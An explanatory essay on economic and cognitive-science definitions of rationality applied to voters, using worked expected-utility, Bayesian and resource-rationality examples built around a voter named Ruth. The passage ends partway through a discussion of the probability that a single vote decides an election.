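# Are Voters Rational? Economic and Cognitive-Science Definitions of Rationality

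## How economists define a rational voter

Economists, political scientists, psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades over whether voters are rational. Millions of people choose a government in an election, but most know little about policy and none can expect to decide the result alone. Critics point out that voters change their answers when a pollster rewords a question, hold mistaken beliefs about the economy and punish governments for floods. Defenders answer that much of this makes sense given what voters want and how little time they have for politics.

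Economists usually call a voter rational if the vote maximises *expected utility*, whatever the voter wants. Cognitive scientists ask whether the voter makes good use of limited time, knowledge and computing power. In *Human Nature in Politics*, Herbert Simon (1985) called the economists' standard *substantive rationality*. An observer can apply it knowing only the voter's goals and situation, not how the voter thinks.

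### One voter, two candidates

Ruth lives in a town whose hospital may close. Hale, the mayor, says a private donor will keep it open. Moreno, his challenger, wants to save it with a new local tax. Suppose Ruth cares about only three outcomes, and each has a *utility*, a number that represents how strongly she prefers it. The table gives each outcome's utility and the probability she attaches to it under each candidate.

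| Outcome | Ruth's utility | Probability if Hale wins | Probability if Moreno wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital open, no new tax | 10 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Hospital open, new tax | 6 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Hospital closed | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A candidate's expected utility is the average of these utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Hale's is 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.2. Moreno's is 0.1 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 5.2. If Ruth votes, the rational vote is for Moreno. Whether to vote at all is a separate calculation, because one ballot almost never decides an election.

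Hale's expected utility for Ruth depends on whether the donor is real. Before the campaign's last week, Ruth thinks the probability of this is 0.4, which is her *prior*. Hale's expected utility is 7.2 if the donor is real and 2.2 if not, and weighting these by 0.4 and 0.6 gives the overall figure of 4.2. Ruth prefers Hale to Moreno once her probability that the donor is real passes 0.6.

Then the local paper reports that it has seen the donor's bank guarantee. Ruth thinks the paper would print such a story with probability 0.8 if the donor were real and 0.2 if not, since reporters sometimes fall for forgeries. Probability theory determines how she should revise her prior, a method called *Bayesian updating*. She multiplies her prior of 0.4 by 0.8 to get 0.32, multiplies the remaining 0.6 by 0.2 to get 0.12, and divides 0.32 by their sum, 0.44. Her preferences haven't changed, but she switches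 to Hale because her confidence in the donor rises to about 0.73, which raises Hale's expected utility to about 5.8.

### The conditions behind the sum

Economists can't observe numbers like 6 and 0.4 in a voter's head, so they justify believing in them by working backwards from the voter's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a method that the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later developed. To apply it to Ruth, an economist would offer her a choice between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble between the best outcome and the worst. If she is indifferent when the gamble gives a 0.6 chance of the best, then the middle outcome lies six tenths of the way up her scale. The end points of 0 and 10 are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, but the relative spacing of the outcomes is not.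 If the middle outcome were at 3 instead of 6, Ruth would still rank the three outcomes in the same order, but Hale would now beat Moreno by 3.6 to 3.1.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 that such numbers can represent the choices of anyone whose preferences meet four conditions. *Completeness* requires that, of any two options, Ruth prefers one or is indifferent. *Transitivity* requires that if she likes Moreno at least as much as Hale, and Hale at least as much as a third candidate, she likes Moreno at least as much as the third. *Continuity* requires that for any option she ranks between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good to her, so that nothing is infinitely better than anything else. *Independence* requires that a risk shared by two options not reverse her preference between them. For example, if a court has a one-in-ten chance of annulling the election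 and appointing an administrator, whoever wins, that chance must not change which candidate she prefers.

These conditions are more demanding than they look, and completeness is especially demanding in politics. According to the encyclopedia entry, it is doubtful that a person must be able to compare a world in which two more people learn to read with one in which two more people live to sixty. Governments constantly make choices of that kind. Transitivity has a better-known defence, the *money pump*. Someone who holds A but prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will trade A for B, B for C and C for A, paying a small sum at one of the steps, and end up with A again and less money. People do violate some of the conditions, for instance by changing their preference when the same policy is described in different words. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2018) point out in *Rationality in Economics* that a person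 who does so breaks no law of logic and need not be irrational in the legal or psychological sense.

The 1944 theorem assumes the probabilities are known, as they are in roulette, but no one knows the odds of a hospital closing under Mayor Hale. The statistician Leonard Savage removed that restriction in the 1950s. He started from preferences among *acts*, each of which leads to some outcome in every possible state of the world. If those preferences meet his conditions, they yield a utility for each outcome and a probability for each state. Savage interpreted these probabilities as the person's degrees of belief.

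Such a theorem tells us less about Ruth's mind than people often suppose. It guarantees that an observer can describe her as maximising expected utility if her preferences are orderly, but it doesn't show that she calculates anything. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Rationality*, report that economists themselves waver between two readings. On the first, rationality is only consistency of choice, and a utility function is shorthand for a pattern of behaviour. On the second, beliefs and desires are real mental states that explain the choice. Blume and Easley think most working economists hold the second view whatever they say, and that only a straw man believes the mind runs a maximising algorithm. Among philosophers, Elliott, in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, argues that choices leave beliefs and desires radically underdetermined despite Savage's theorem, and Meacham and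 Weisberg (2011) deny that theorems of this type can supply the foundations of decision theory at all. For elections the difficulty is severe even without these philosophical arguments, because a ballot for Moreno looks the same whether the voter doubts the donor or does not mind the tax.

Another problem Savage saw is that his conditions imply that a person knows every logical consequence of her beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes his example of someone who must bet on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Savage suspected that any attempt to include the cost of thinking in the theory would end in paradox, but he could not prove it.

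### Fixed tastes and moving beliefs

Economists often say they take a voter's priors and utilities as fixed. For utilities, this means they don't judge whether what a voter wants is reasonable. Ruth's neighbour Omar shares her original beliefs but detests the tax, and gives the middle outcome a utility of 1. His sum comes to 3.2 for Hale and 1.7 for Moreno, so he votes for Hale. Neither he nor Ruth has made a mistake. A voter who wanted the hospital closed out of spite, and voted accordingly, would also count as rational.

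Assuming fixed preferences also limits what a campaign can do. Anthony Downs's *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957) treats each citizen's "political taste structure" as fixed, so if everyone knew everything, no persuader could change a vote. Persuasion works in the model only because voters lack facts. Persuaders supply the facts that favour their side, so a voter can be misled by statements that are all true. The model does not allow for a speech that makes Omar care more about his sick neighbours. Elster (1986) distinguishes politics that adds up given preferences from politics that transforms them through rational discussion. The economists' definition treats politics in the first way.

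Priors are fixed in a weaker sense. The theory does not say where they come from, and they can differ from person to person. But once a voter has a prior, only evidence may change it. Take Lena, who has Ruth's utilities but trusts Hale less and starts with a probability of 0.1 that the donor is real. The newspaper story raises this to about 0.31, still well below the 0.6 she needs to switch, so she stays with Moreno. Ruth and Lena read the same article and applied the same rule, but voted for different people. A second, independent story of the same quality would bring Lena to 0.64, and she would switch. She may not become more confident that the donor is real because the thought of a rescued hospital is pleasant.

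### Three standards that share a name

So far "rational" has meant *coherent*, which requires that preferences be consistent and that beliefs obey the laws of probability. Economists also use the word for two standards that coherence does not imply.

One standard is *rational expectations*, the assumption that people's beliefs are correct on average. Simon associates it with the economists Robert Lucas and Thomas Sargent, whose school assumed that each participant in the economy has a more or less accurate model of it. The strict version requires everyone's beliefs to match the true probabilities, while looser versions allow errors as long as they do not all lean the same way. Blume and Easley call the name a misuse of the word "rational", arguing that acting in one's perceived best interest is different from having accurate perceptions. They also reject the usual defence, that people with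 wrong beliefs would notice and correct them, because economic research on learning does not support it in complex environments.

The other is *narrow self-interest*, which many critics of economics, and some economists, treat as part of rationality. Dhami and al-Nowaihi show why it is an added assumption: the same theorems still hold if outcomes are defined to include what other people get. Blume and Easley say that the insistence on self-regarding preferences "is a matter of style", and note that preferences about other people can describe racism as readily as altruism.

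A voter can therefore meet one standard of rationality and fail another. Carl has a very strong prior and is sure that unemployment jumps whenever the party he dislikes takes office. Suppose that it is in fact as likely to fall as to rise. If he votes to protect his own job, his choice is coherent and self-interested, but his belief fails the test of rational expectations. Now suppose that Ruth's probabilities are accurate, that she has private insurance and will never use the town's hospital, and that she votes for Moreno and the tax because other people need the hospital. She is coherent and well informed, but irrational by the standard of narrow self-interest. A claim that voters are irrational needs to specify which standard they fail, because evidence that they fail one is often no evidence that they fail the others.

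### Advice, description and "as if"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* separates three uses of expected utility theory. The theory can be a norm for how people ought to choose, a description of how they do choose, or a way to predict their choices without claiming to describe the thinking behind them. Evidence bears on these uses differently. If voters regularly break the independence condition, the description is false, but the norm may still be good advice.

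Economists sometimes move from a claim about how people should choose to a claim about how they do choose. Textbooks defend transitivity with the money pump and then assume that consumers' preferences are transitive to explain demand. Blume and Easley object that the money pump shows at most what people should avoid. Whether people do avoid it is a question of fact, and Blume and Easley call a theory of behaviour that rests only on such arguments metaphysics.

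Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of the predictive use. In his example, an expert billiard player makes his shots *as if* he knew the geometry and could solve the equations very quickly. The hypothesis predicts his shots even though he does neither. Friedman held that one should judge a theory by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions, so the fact that people do not calculate does not count against it. He also argued that business firms that fail to maximise profits, for whatever reason, lose money and shrink, so the firms that remain behave as the theory predicts.

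That second argument does not apply well to elections. A firm that misjudges its market may go bankrupt, but a citizen who misjudges the candidates keeps the right to vote and suffers almost nothing from the error, since the election result would have been the same without it. For voters, the "as if" defence therefore has to rest on successful predictions alone. Even a good record of prediction would not show whether any particular voter reasons well, because the defence does not claim to describe reasoning.

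### How Downs carried the definition into politics

Simon dates the arrival of the economic view in political science to 1957. The rule for voters that Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Democracy*, laid down in that year is a subtraction:

E(U_A) − E(U_B)

Here A is the party in office, B is the opposition, E stands for expected value, and U is the citizen's *utility income* over the next term, meaning all the benefits she gets from government, such as policing and clean water. She votes for the incumbents if the difference is positive, votes for the opposition if it is negative, and abstains if it is zero. With Hale in office, Ruth's original figure is 4.2 − 5.2 = −1.0, so she votes for Moreno. Downs allowed for altruism because, he argued, charity is often a great source of benefit to the giver.

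Most of Downs's chapter on voting deals with how a citizen could estimate the two terms. Because no party does everything it promises, she cannot just compare platforms, so she starts with the election period now ending. She compares the benefits she received with those she thinks the opposition would have given her over the same years. She then adjusts for trends, giving some credit to a government that blundered early but has since improved. She grades the incumbents against earlier governments only if the parties look identical. Downs admitted that even the best-informed voter cannot do the full calculation across every field of government action. People judge by the few areas where the parties differ enough to make an impression, and because gathering information takes time and effort, a rational citizen will leave much of it uncollected.

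In its first chapter, *An Economic Theory of Democracy* applies the word "rational" only to means, never to ends. A monk who empties his mind of all logical thought in order to contemplate God is rational in the economic sense, because that is an efficient way to reach his goal. Downs then narrowed the definition with the example of a man who prefers party A but votes for party B because his wife has a tantrum whenever he does not. Downs granted that the vote may be perfectly sensible for the man personally, but classed it as irrational in the model because elections exist to select governments and this man is using his ballot for something else.

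He restricted the goals that count because otherwise every vote would be rational, since the voter must have wanted something from it. The theory would then exclude nothing. The restriction gives the theory content, but it also means that a voter may be called irrational because of the restriction and not because of faulty reasoning. The husband, for example, would pass Savage's test.

Downs also wanted to show that costly information leads rational voters into systematic error, so he needed a way to tell a rational person's mistakes from irrationality. His test was whether the person would correct the mistake. A rational voter who keeps making the same mistake will stop once she discovers it, provided the gain from stopping exceeds the cost, whereas an irrational voter will carry on. Downs rejected intentions as a criterion because people with severe delusions, he observed, often act with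 perfect logic on what they believe. He conceded that his own test is often hypothetical, since many voters never discover their mistakes and nobody can observe what they would have done if they had.

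## How cognitive scientists define a rational agent

An economist can work out Ruth's rational vote from her utilities and probabilities alone. Cognitive scientists also ask how she decided, and whether someone with her knowledge, memory and free time could have used a better method.

### What an observer has to know

In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon illustrated the difference between the two kinds of rationality with the problem of feeding someone adequately for the least money. Given the prices and nutritional content of the available foods, buying the cheapest adequate diet is substantively rational, however the shopper found it. Simon called behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, so judging whether the shopper is procedurally rational requires studying how they chose. He borrowed the terms from constitutional law, where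 judges can assess the fairness of a procedure or of its result.

An observer applying the substantive standard needs to know only the person's goals and the facts of her situation. Simon wrote in 1985 that an observer applying the procedural standard needs to know the person's goals, what information she has, how she pictures the situation and what inferences she can draw. Under this standard, the objective facts matter only so far as they have shaped that picture.

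Suppose the donor's bank guarantee is a forgery that fooled the newspaper. An observer who knows this will say that Moreno was the hospital's best chance and that Ruth should not have switched to Hale. An observer applying the procedural standard will check whether she drew sensible conclusions from the story she read, which she did. Savage's theory falls between these two standards, because it uses Ruth's own probabilities but assumes she can do any calculation instantly.

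That assumption fails even for some problems that are easy to state. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through twenty cities has about 60 quadrillion routes to compare. Telling him to take the shortest one doesn't help him find it. He needs a method that finds a good route in reasonable time. Similarly, Simon reported that expert chess players seldom consider as many as 100 continuations before a move. They recognise familiar patterns, look at a few promising moves and stop when they find one that is good enough, which Simon called *satisficing*.

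People also miss the best answer in much simpler tasks. In one experiment that Simon described, subjects saw a random sequence in which 70% of the symbols were X and 30% were O, and earned a reward each time they predicted the next symbol correctly. Always predicting X would have been right 70% of the time, but almost nobody did that. Subjects looked for a pattern and guessed X about 70% of the time, which made them right only 58% of the time.

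### Why Simon avoided the word "irrational"

In 1985 Simon listed what critics usually mean when they call people irrational. A person may follow an impulse that conflicts with more important goals, start from wrong facts, draw the wrong conclusion from correct ones, overlook an alternative or forecast badly. Simon preferred to call all of these bounded rationality rather than irrationality, because people usually still have reasons for doing them.

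Simon allowed that passion can take over a decision and leave no room for thought, but he considered such extreme cases exceptional. More often, people neglect things because they can attend to very little at once. Short-term memory holds about six familiar items. He mentioned the hypothesis that campaign speeches work mainly by drawing attention to issues on which the candidate has broad support, and much less by changing minds. A voter who thinks only about the hospital because nobody has mentioned the schools may be reasoning well about part of the problem.

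Simon's list is less strict than his definition, which requires a person to use methods of choice as effective as their abilities permit. If Ruth could easily have read the newspaper story correctly but misread it out of carelessness, she had a reason for her vote but did not choose as well as she could have. Later accounts keep the stricter requirement and try to make it exact.

### From "good enough" to "best possible"

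Lieder and Griffiths (2020) point out in *Resource-rational analysis* that infinitely many mental mechanisms fit a loose notion of bounded rationality. Researchers have tried to narrow them down by working out which mechanism would be best.

In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson set out an approach called *rational analysis*. A researcher states the goal of a mental ability, models the environment to which it is adapted, assumes as little as possible about the mind's limits, and derives the best behaviour. If experiments contradict the result, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again. Anderson and a colleague had already applied this approach to memory. People remember best what they have met often and recently, and in ordinary life they are also most likely to need those facts again. A memory that keeps such facts easy to recall and lets others fade is therefore well adapted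 to its environment.

Rational analysis can show that an apparent reasoning error is sensible. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Oaksford and Chater showed in 1994 that optimal information seeking could explain the classic logical fallacy of testing a rule by examining cases that fit it and neglecting those that could refute it. Suppose someone suspects that everyone who eats a certain restaurant's oysters falls ill. A healthy person who had eaten them would refute this, so the logical approach is to question healthy people. But if hardly anyone in town has eaten the oysters, most healthy people won't have tried them, and questioning sick people is likely to be more informative.

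As Lieder and Griffiths note, rational analysis cannot explain mistakes that come from a shortage of time or memory, because it assumes almost no such shortage. Computer scientists had already worked on that problem. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), wanted a definition of rationality that a real machine could satisfy, and found three existing ones inadequate:

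- A *perfectly rational* agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is impossible if choosing takes time.
- A *calculatively rational* agent eventually finds the action that would have been best when it began. A chess program of this kind could take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long to choose the right move.
- A *metalevel rational* agent finds the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision, but finding that combination is often harder than the original problem.

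Russell and Subramanian proposed *bounded optimality* instead. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the best program that its hardware can run in the environment it faces. They compared whole programs rather than single decisions because a program produces both the agent's actions and its calculations. The human counterpart of a program is a habit of thought. Suppose Ruth always trusts the local paper on town matters, and no other habit she could manage would serve her better over the years. She is then bounded-optimal even when the paper misleads her by printing a forgery. A single vote, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence of whether she is bounded-optimal.

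In *Computational rationality*, Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum (2015) define the term as finding the decision with the highest expected utility while taking the costs of computation into account. In one example, a driver on the way to give a presentation sees a traffic jam ahead and has seconds to decide whether to take the last exit for miles. She also has to decide how far ahead to imagine each route, and whether to pull over and think. Further thought usually adds less and less, while the losses from delay keep growing, so at some point she should stop and act. They also describe an emergency medicine program built on this principle, which keeps narrowing its estimate of a patient's condition, recalculates the value of narrowing it further, and recommends treatment when that value reaches zero.

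Cognitive scientists also suggest that some errors result from limiting mental effort. Readers of "The horse raced past the barn fell" take "raced" as the main verb and have to start again at "fell". A reader who considers only a few interpretations at once will sometimes drop the correct one before reaching the evidence for it.

### The formula for resource rationality

Lieder and Griffiths bring these ideas together in one definition. A person is *resource-rational* if she uses the mental procedure whose expected benefit, minus its expected cost, is highest. In slightly simplified notation:

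h* = argmax<sub>h ∈ H<sub>B</sub></sub> { E[u(result)] − E[cost(t<sub>h</sub>, ρ, λ)] }

"Argmax" picks out the procedure that makes the expression in braces as large as possible.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| h | A mental procedure, such as "trust the local paper" or "compare both plans line by line" |
| H<sub>B</sub> | All the procedures that a particular brain, B, can carry out |
| result | The judgement, decision or new belief that the procedure produces |
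| u(result) | The utility of that result |
| t<sub>h</sub> | The time the procedure takes |
| ρ | The mental resources it uses or blocks during that time, such as attention |
| λ | The cost, per unit of time, of having one unit of those resources unavailable for other things |
| E[…] | The average over what might happen, weighted by probability, given the person's starting beliefs, what she observes and her environment |
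| h* | The resource-rational procedure |

The term λ makes the answer depend on the rest of a person's life. Ruth gives up little by spending an evening on the hospital's accounts in a quiet week, but a great deal when her child is ill, so her best procedure may change even though her preferences and the candidates have not.

Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good procedures for most decisions, and that people use these without having to solve the equation in their heads. Because evolution and learning work from limited experience, Lieder and Griffiths also give a second version of the equation, which defines the best procedure relative to the information available about the environment rather than the environment as it is.

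Simon had considered this kind of definition in 1976 and thought it changed little. He wrote that one can always introduce a cost of computation and calculate the best time to stop, but he still regarded the outcome as satisficing. The researcher's task had changed from describing the best solution to devising workable ways of making reasonable choices.

### How much evidence is worth gathering

Ines has just moved to Ruth's town. A radio station offers her a prize of 100 for correctly saying whether the hospital's donor is real, which she thinks is 50% likely. She can phone townspeople, each of whom is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and she gives the majority's answer. Each call takes time and trouble that she values at 5, in the same units as the prize.

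With three calls, she wins if all three people are right (34.3%) or if exactly two are (44.1%), a total of 78.4%.

| Calls | Chance of being right | Total cost | Average net gain, prize of 100 | Average net gain, prize of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| 1 | 70% | 5 | 65 | 695 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 15 | 63.4 | 769 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 25 | 58.7 | 812 |
| 15 | 95.0% | 75 | 20 | 875 |

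With a prize of 100, Ines should make one call. Two more calls would cost 10 but raise her chances by only 8.4 percentage points, which is worth 8.4. A second call alone would not help, because it would either agree with the first or leave her tossing a coin, and her overall chance would stay at 70%. With a prize of 1,000, she should make fifteen calls. If the prize is below 25, she should guess without calling anyone. Citizens may be in a similar position if they personally gain little from working out which candidate is better.

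If Ines stops after one call, she ignores most of the available evidence. That is still the best procedure if the prize is 100, but if the prize is 1,000 it costs her 180 on average. Resource rationality is therefore a standard that people can fail to meet, but we need to know the costs and the stakes to judge whether they have.

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) argue in *One and Done* that people often sample in their heads, calling to mind one or a few possibilities in proportion to their probability and acting on those. In one of the studies they discuss, people predicted the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to the Bayesian ideal, but individual answers varied about as much as real baking times do, as if each person had recalled a cake or two. The same process would produce the result Simon reported, because someone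 who predicts by recalling one earlier symbol at random will say X 70% of the time. Vul and colleagues calculate that when samples take time, many quick and slightly worse decisions can bring more reward in the long run than fewer careful ones.

Lieder and Griffiths's theory implies that people should think harder when more is at stake. They cite experiments in which higher payments moved people towards always choosing the better option. They also review planning experiments in which participants achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, although their steps matched the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. In judgements about moving dots, people collected more evidence than optimal.

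Those tasks repeat many times and reward good performance, whereas a voter chooses only every few years and rarely learns what the other candidate would have done. Lieder and Griffiths warn that their approach is hard to apply where people have little relevant experience or face no serious consequences for poor performance, since nothing then pushes their mental procedures towards the optimum. They add that resource rationality is compatible with questionable beliefs about subjects far from one's important decisions, because a limited mind should give such subjects little thought. So one should expect voters to use methods that take little effort, but cannot presume that these are the best such methods available. To find out, researchers would have to measure people's mental limits independently, since otherwise they could invent a limit to excuse any mistake.

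### Rules that suit their surroundings

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues also built on Simon's idea when they developed the concept of *ecological rationality*. A heuristic is ecologically rational if it works well in the kind of environment where people use it. One example is *take-the-best*, in which a person choosing between two options looks at the most reliable clue first. If the options differ on that clue, she decides on it alone. If they don't, she moves to the next clue. A voter might first check which candidate has kept promises about the hospital, and look at party or experience only if the candidates don't differ on that.

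The usual defence of such rules is that they save effort and lose little accuracy, a trade-off that Lieder and Griffiths' formula already covers. Gigerenzer's group also makes the stronger claim that ignoring information can make a decision *more* accurate. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) lists these *less-is-more effects* among the reasons heuristics can be rational.

A rule that uses less information can predict better when there are few past cases to learn from. Suppose Omar wants to predict whether a candidate will keep a promise, and he remembers six past mayors. If he uses a rule with ten features, including age, party and profession, he can usually find weights that fit all six mayors perfectly. But some of the fit will come from coincidence, perhaps because both mayors who broke their word happened to be dentists. A rule with a single clue fits the six less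 well but is less likely to fit coincidences, so it may predict the seventh mayor better. With records of six hundred mayors, the simple rule's advantage would probably shrink or disappear.

Ecological and resource rationality often lead to similar rules. Lieder and Griffiths describe a computer method that derives optimal procedures from assumptions about how much effort thinking takes. For low-stakes choices in which one outcome is much more likely than the others, it produced a mixture of satisficing and take-the-best that researchers had not described before. In a follow-up experiment, people used that mixture on the kind of problem for which it was optimal. Lieder and Griffiths conclude that anyone who wants to improve people's thinking should teach good heuristics as well as the rules of logic and probability.

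To judge whether a voter's rule is ecologically rational, an observer has to know the objective situation, whereas Simon's procedural standard required knowing only how the voter saw it. For the rule "trust the local paper," the observer has to know whether the paper is reliable. If Hale's brother-in-law becomes the paper's owner and Ruth has no way of knowing, her reasoning is unchanged, but her rule no longer suits its environment.

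### Choosing with the body and the surroundings

In an example that Gigerenzer often uses, a fielder trying to catch a high ball watches it and runs so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. He reaches the place where the ball lands without calculating its trajectory. Gigerenzer wrote about *embodied heuristics* in a collection on embodied bounded rationality that Frontiers in Psychology published in 2023.

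Other theorists apply the idea to thought in general. Gallese, Mastrogiorgio and colleagues (2021), in *Embodied Bounded Rationality*, draw on a literature that treats the body as part of cognition itself, so that a person thinks partly with her body. Mastrogiorgio and Petracca (2016), in *Embodying Rationality*, argue that reasoning arises from a person's ongoing interaction with her environment and depends on its physical resources. They also argue that abstract reasoning is built from the systems that control perception and movement, and that automatic thinking is rooted in how human bodies evolved to fit their surroundings.

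Embodied theorists object to Simon's picture of the mind. Simon compared a thinking person to a digital computer that recognises, stores, copies and compares symbols, one step after another, and he said in 1976 that he was not concerned with sensing or acting at all. Petracca's *Embodying Bounded Rationality* uses the "complete disembodiedness" of this view as a baseline for measuring how far other accounts bring in the body. Simon did acknowledge the body in a 1955 remark, quoted by Lieder and Griffiths, that part of what we call the environment may lie "within the skin of the biological organism". But he treated the body mainly as a source of limits, whereas embodied theorists think it carries out part of our thinking.

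Theories of embodied rationality differ in how far they reject the idea that the mind processes information. In *Embodied Rationality*, a research project that ran from 2023 to 2025, Petracca distinguishes four positions. From mildest to most radical, they are *embodied bounded rationality*, *body rationality*, *extended rationality* and *radical embodied rationality*. Elsewhere, Petracca suggests that a harsh dispute between the older and newer schools of psychology may have kept economists from fully engaging with the newer one.

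*Bounded rationality, enactive problem solving, and the neuroscience of social interaction* (Viale, Gallagher and Gallese, 2023) proposes that people solve problems by acting, getting a response and acting again, especially with other people. Suppose that Ruth, undecided and tired after a week of night shifts, talks to a nurse at the school gate. She sees the nurse's face fall at the mention of Hale, hears herself defend the tax and walks home a supporter of Moreno. On Simon's account, the nurse supplied information that Ruth's mind then processed, whereas on an embodied account the conversation was part of her reasoning, and perhaps her tiredness was too.

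Embodied accounts may well be a better description of how people make up their minds, but they are less useful for judging how well people reason. An observer needs a standard to say that Ruth reasoned badly at the school gate, and these accounts do not yet supply one as definite as Lieder and Griffiths's formula.

### The regress of deciding how to decide

If thinking takes time and effort, Ruth should decide how much to think about her vote. But that decision also takes thought, so she should first decide how much to think about it, and so on without end. Savage had suspected that accounting for the time and effort of thinking would lead to paradox. Thorstad explains that the regress is a threat because it may be impossible to describe Ruth's full problem, and even if someone could, it might have no rational solution. The higher levels also look less and less like problems that a person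 with limited abilities could face.

One reply builds on Simon's definition, which makes an action rational if it comes from a rational procedure. Some theorists prove that, under certain conditions, the levels converge to a limit, and the best option there determines what is rational at every level below. Thorstad objects that this forces the same verdict on every level. He uses a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, although it costs 5. Since checking takes effort, it may be rational not to double-check every answer that comes easily. Thorstad wants to accept this and still call the wrong answer, and the reasoning behind it, irrational. He cannot do both if the rationality of the answer depends entirely on the decision not to check.

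According to Thorstad, Elster thinks the regress should end when a person decides at some level to stop deliberating and do something satisfactory. Thorstad replies that the person also has to decide what counts as satisfactory, so the regress continues. He also thinks "good enough" is too weak a standard for actions. For example, someone makes a mistake if she could sell her house for more with no added delay or risk but refuses because the lower price is satisfactory.

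His own solution is *level separation*, which means judging the action, the method of choosing it and the choice of method separately, and asking at each level whether the person did the best thing available. The time and effort spent thinking count when judging methods but not actions. Since each level is an ordinary decision problem, nobody needs to solve them all at once, and on many views people face only the first few. Thorstad gives the example of a traveller who books the first hotel room that costs under $150, is within five miles of her conference, has three stars and offers breakfast. She misses a much better room for $100 because it is six miles away. Her booking was irrational even though her method may have been rational.

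By this reasoning, Ruth's vote for Hale can be a mistake even if her habit of trusting the paper is sound, and people who argue about whether she is "rational" may only be disagreeing about whether to judge the vote or the habit. Lieder and Griffiths avoid much of the regress differently, by leaving most of the choice of methods to evolution and learning. They concede that a person may still need heuristics for choosing among heuristics, and that researchers do not yet know how well people make that choice.

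### When exact inference is impossible

Bayesian updating was easy for Ruth because she had only two possibilities to consider, a real donor and a false one. The number of possibilities grows very quickly in larger problems. Vul and colleagues note that six variables could be connected by cause and effect in more than three million ways. To update exactly, a voter who wonders how taxes, wages, prices, interest rates, migration and unemployment affect one another would have to revise more than three million probabilities whenever she read the news. Gershman and colleagues add that exact inference in the networks computer scientists use for such problems is *NP-hard*, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

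Defenders of Bayesian accounts answer that people approximate the ideal by drawing samples. Vul and colleagues report a 2008 objection by Mozer, Pashler and Homaei that this stretches the word "approximate". The three would have accepted a model in which each person drew about twenty samples, but said that a model with two samples is a different kind of theory. Vul and colleagues reply that a person can make a good decision without an accurate picture of the probabilities. Ines has a poor estimate after one phone call, but with a prize of 100 she could not have done better by making more calls.

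Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij raised a more serious objection in 2011, arguing that even an adequate approximation takes too much computing for problems of this kind. But such hardness results concern the worst cases, and Gershman and colleagues stress that approximations can exploit the structure of real problems. Six economic variables are not connected at random, and a voter may do well enough by considering two or three connections. Whether politics is regular enough for that is an empirical question.

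The objection does not apply to bounded optimality and resource rationality, because they only compare procedures that the person's brain can carry out. One of those procedures must be the best, or tied for best, so the standard is always attainable. But the best available procedure may still be a poor one, and a voter who uses it may be badly wrong about subjects such as taxes and wages.

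## Voting when one ballot almost never decides the result

Ruth's earlier sums told her which candidate to vote for, but not whether voting was worth the trip. In the usual formula, a rational citizen votes only if

PB − C > 0

P is the probability that her vote is *decisive*, meaning that the result would have been different without it. B is how much better off she would be if her preferred candidate won, and C is the time and trouble of voting. Economists usually credit the argument to Downs, but Keith Dowding, in *Is it Rational to Vote?* (2005), traces the formula's standard form to later work by the economist Gordon Tullock and the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook. Downs worried more that a tiny P gives citizens little reason to learn about the candidates.

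Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated the chance that one vote would decide the 2008 US presidential election, using forecasts from a week before it. The chance was 1 in 60 million for the average voter and about 1 in 10 million for voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado.

Suppose Ruth lives in the United States and is deciding whether to vote for president. She expects to be $5,000 better off under her candidate, and voting takes an hour that she values at $10. With the average voter's P, the expected benefit of her vote is $5,000 divided by 60 million, which is less than a hundredth of a cent. Her candidate's victory would have to be worth $600 million to her to justify the hour, or $100 million if she lived in New Mexico. Yet more than 130 million Americans voted that year. Political scientists call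 this mismatch the *paradox of voting*.

Some of them answer that people ignore the cost of voting because it is so small. But on these figures C would have to be below a hundredth of a cent, and almost everyone values even five minutes of their time at more than that.

### How small the chance is

One vote decides a US presidential election only if the voter's state is tied and the winner needs that state's electoral votes. Gelman and his co-authors used poll-based forecasts to estimate the probability that a state would be needed, then multiplied it by the probability of a tie there if it was. An analyst who posts as pakremp repeated the calculation for 2016. New Hampshire had a 4% chance of being needed and, in that case, a 1 in 40,000 chance of a tie, so a voter there had about a 1 in 1 million chance of deciding the election. California had a 61% chance of being needed, but a tie there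 was so improbable that a voter's chance was 1 in 7 billion. In Wyoming it was 1 in 30 billion.

Other published estimates are much further apart, mostly because of what they assume about how voters lean. Dowding reports that the economist Dennis Mueller put P at 0.00006 by treating every voter as equally likely to choose either candidate. Carling changed each voter's probability of choosing one candidate from 0.5 to 0.499 and got a P of 10<sup>-90</sup>. With 100 million voters, that change puts the other candidate 200,000 votes ahead on average, while chance typically moves the margin by only about 10,000. Both calculations treat the voters' leanings as known to a thousandth, but no pollster knows them that well, and the uncertainty makes a tie far more likely than Carling's figure implies.

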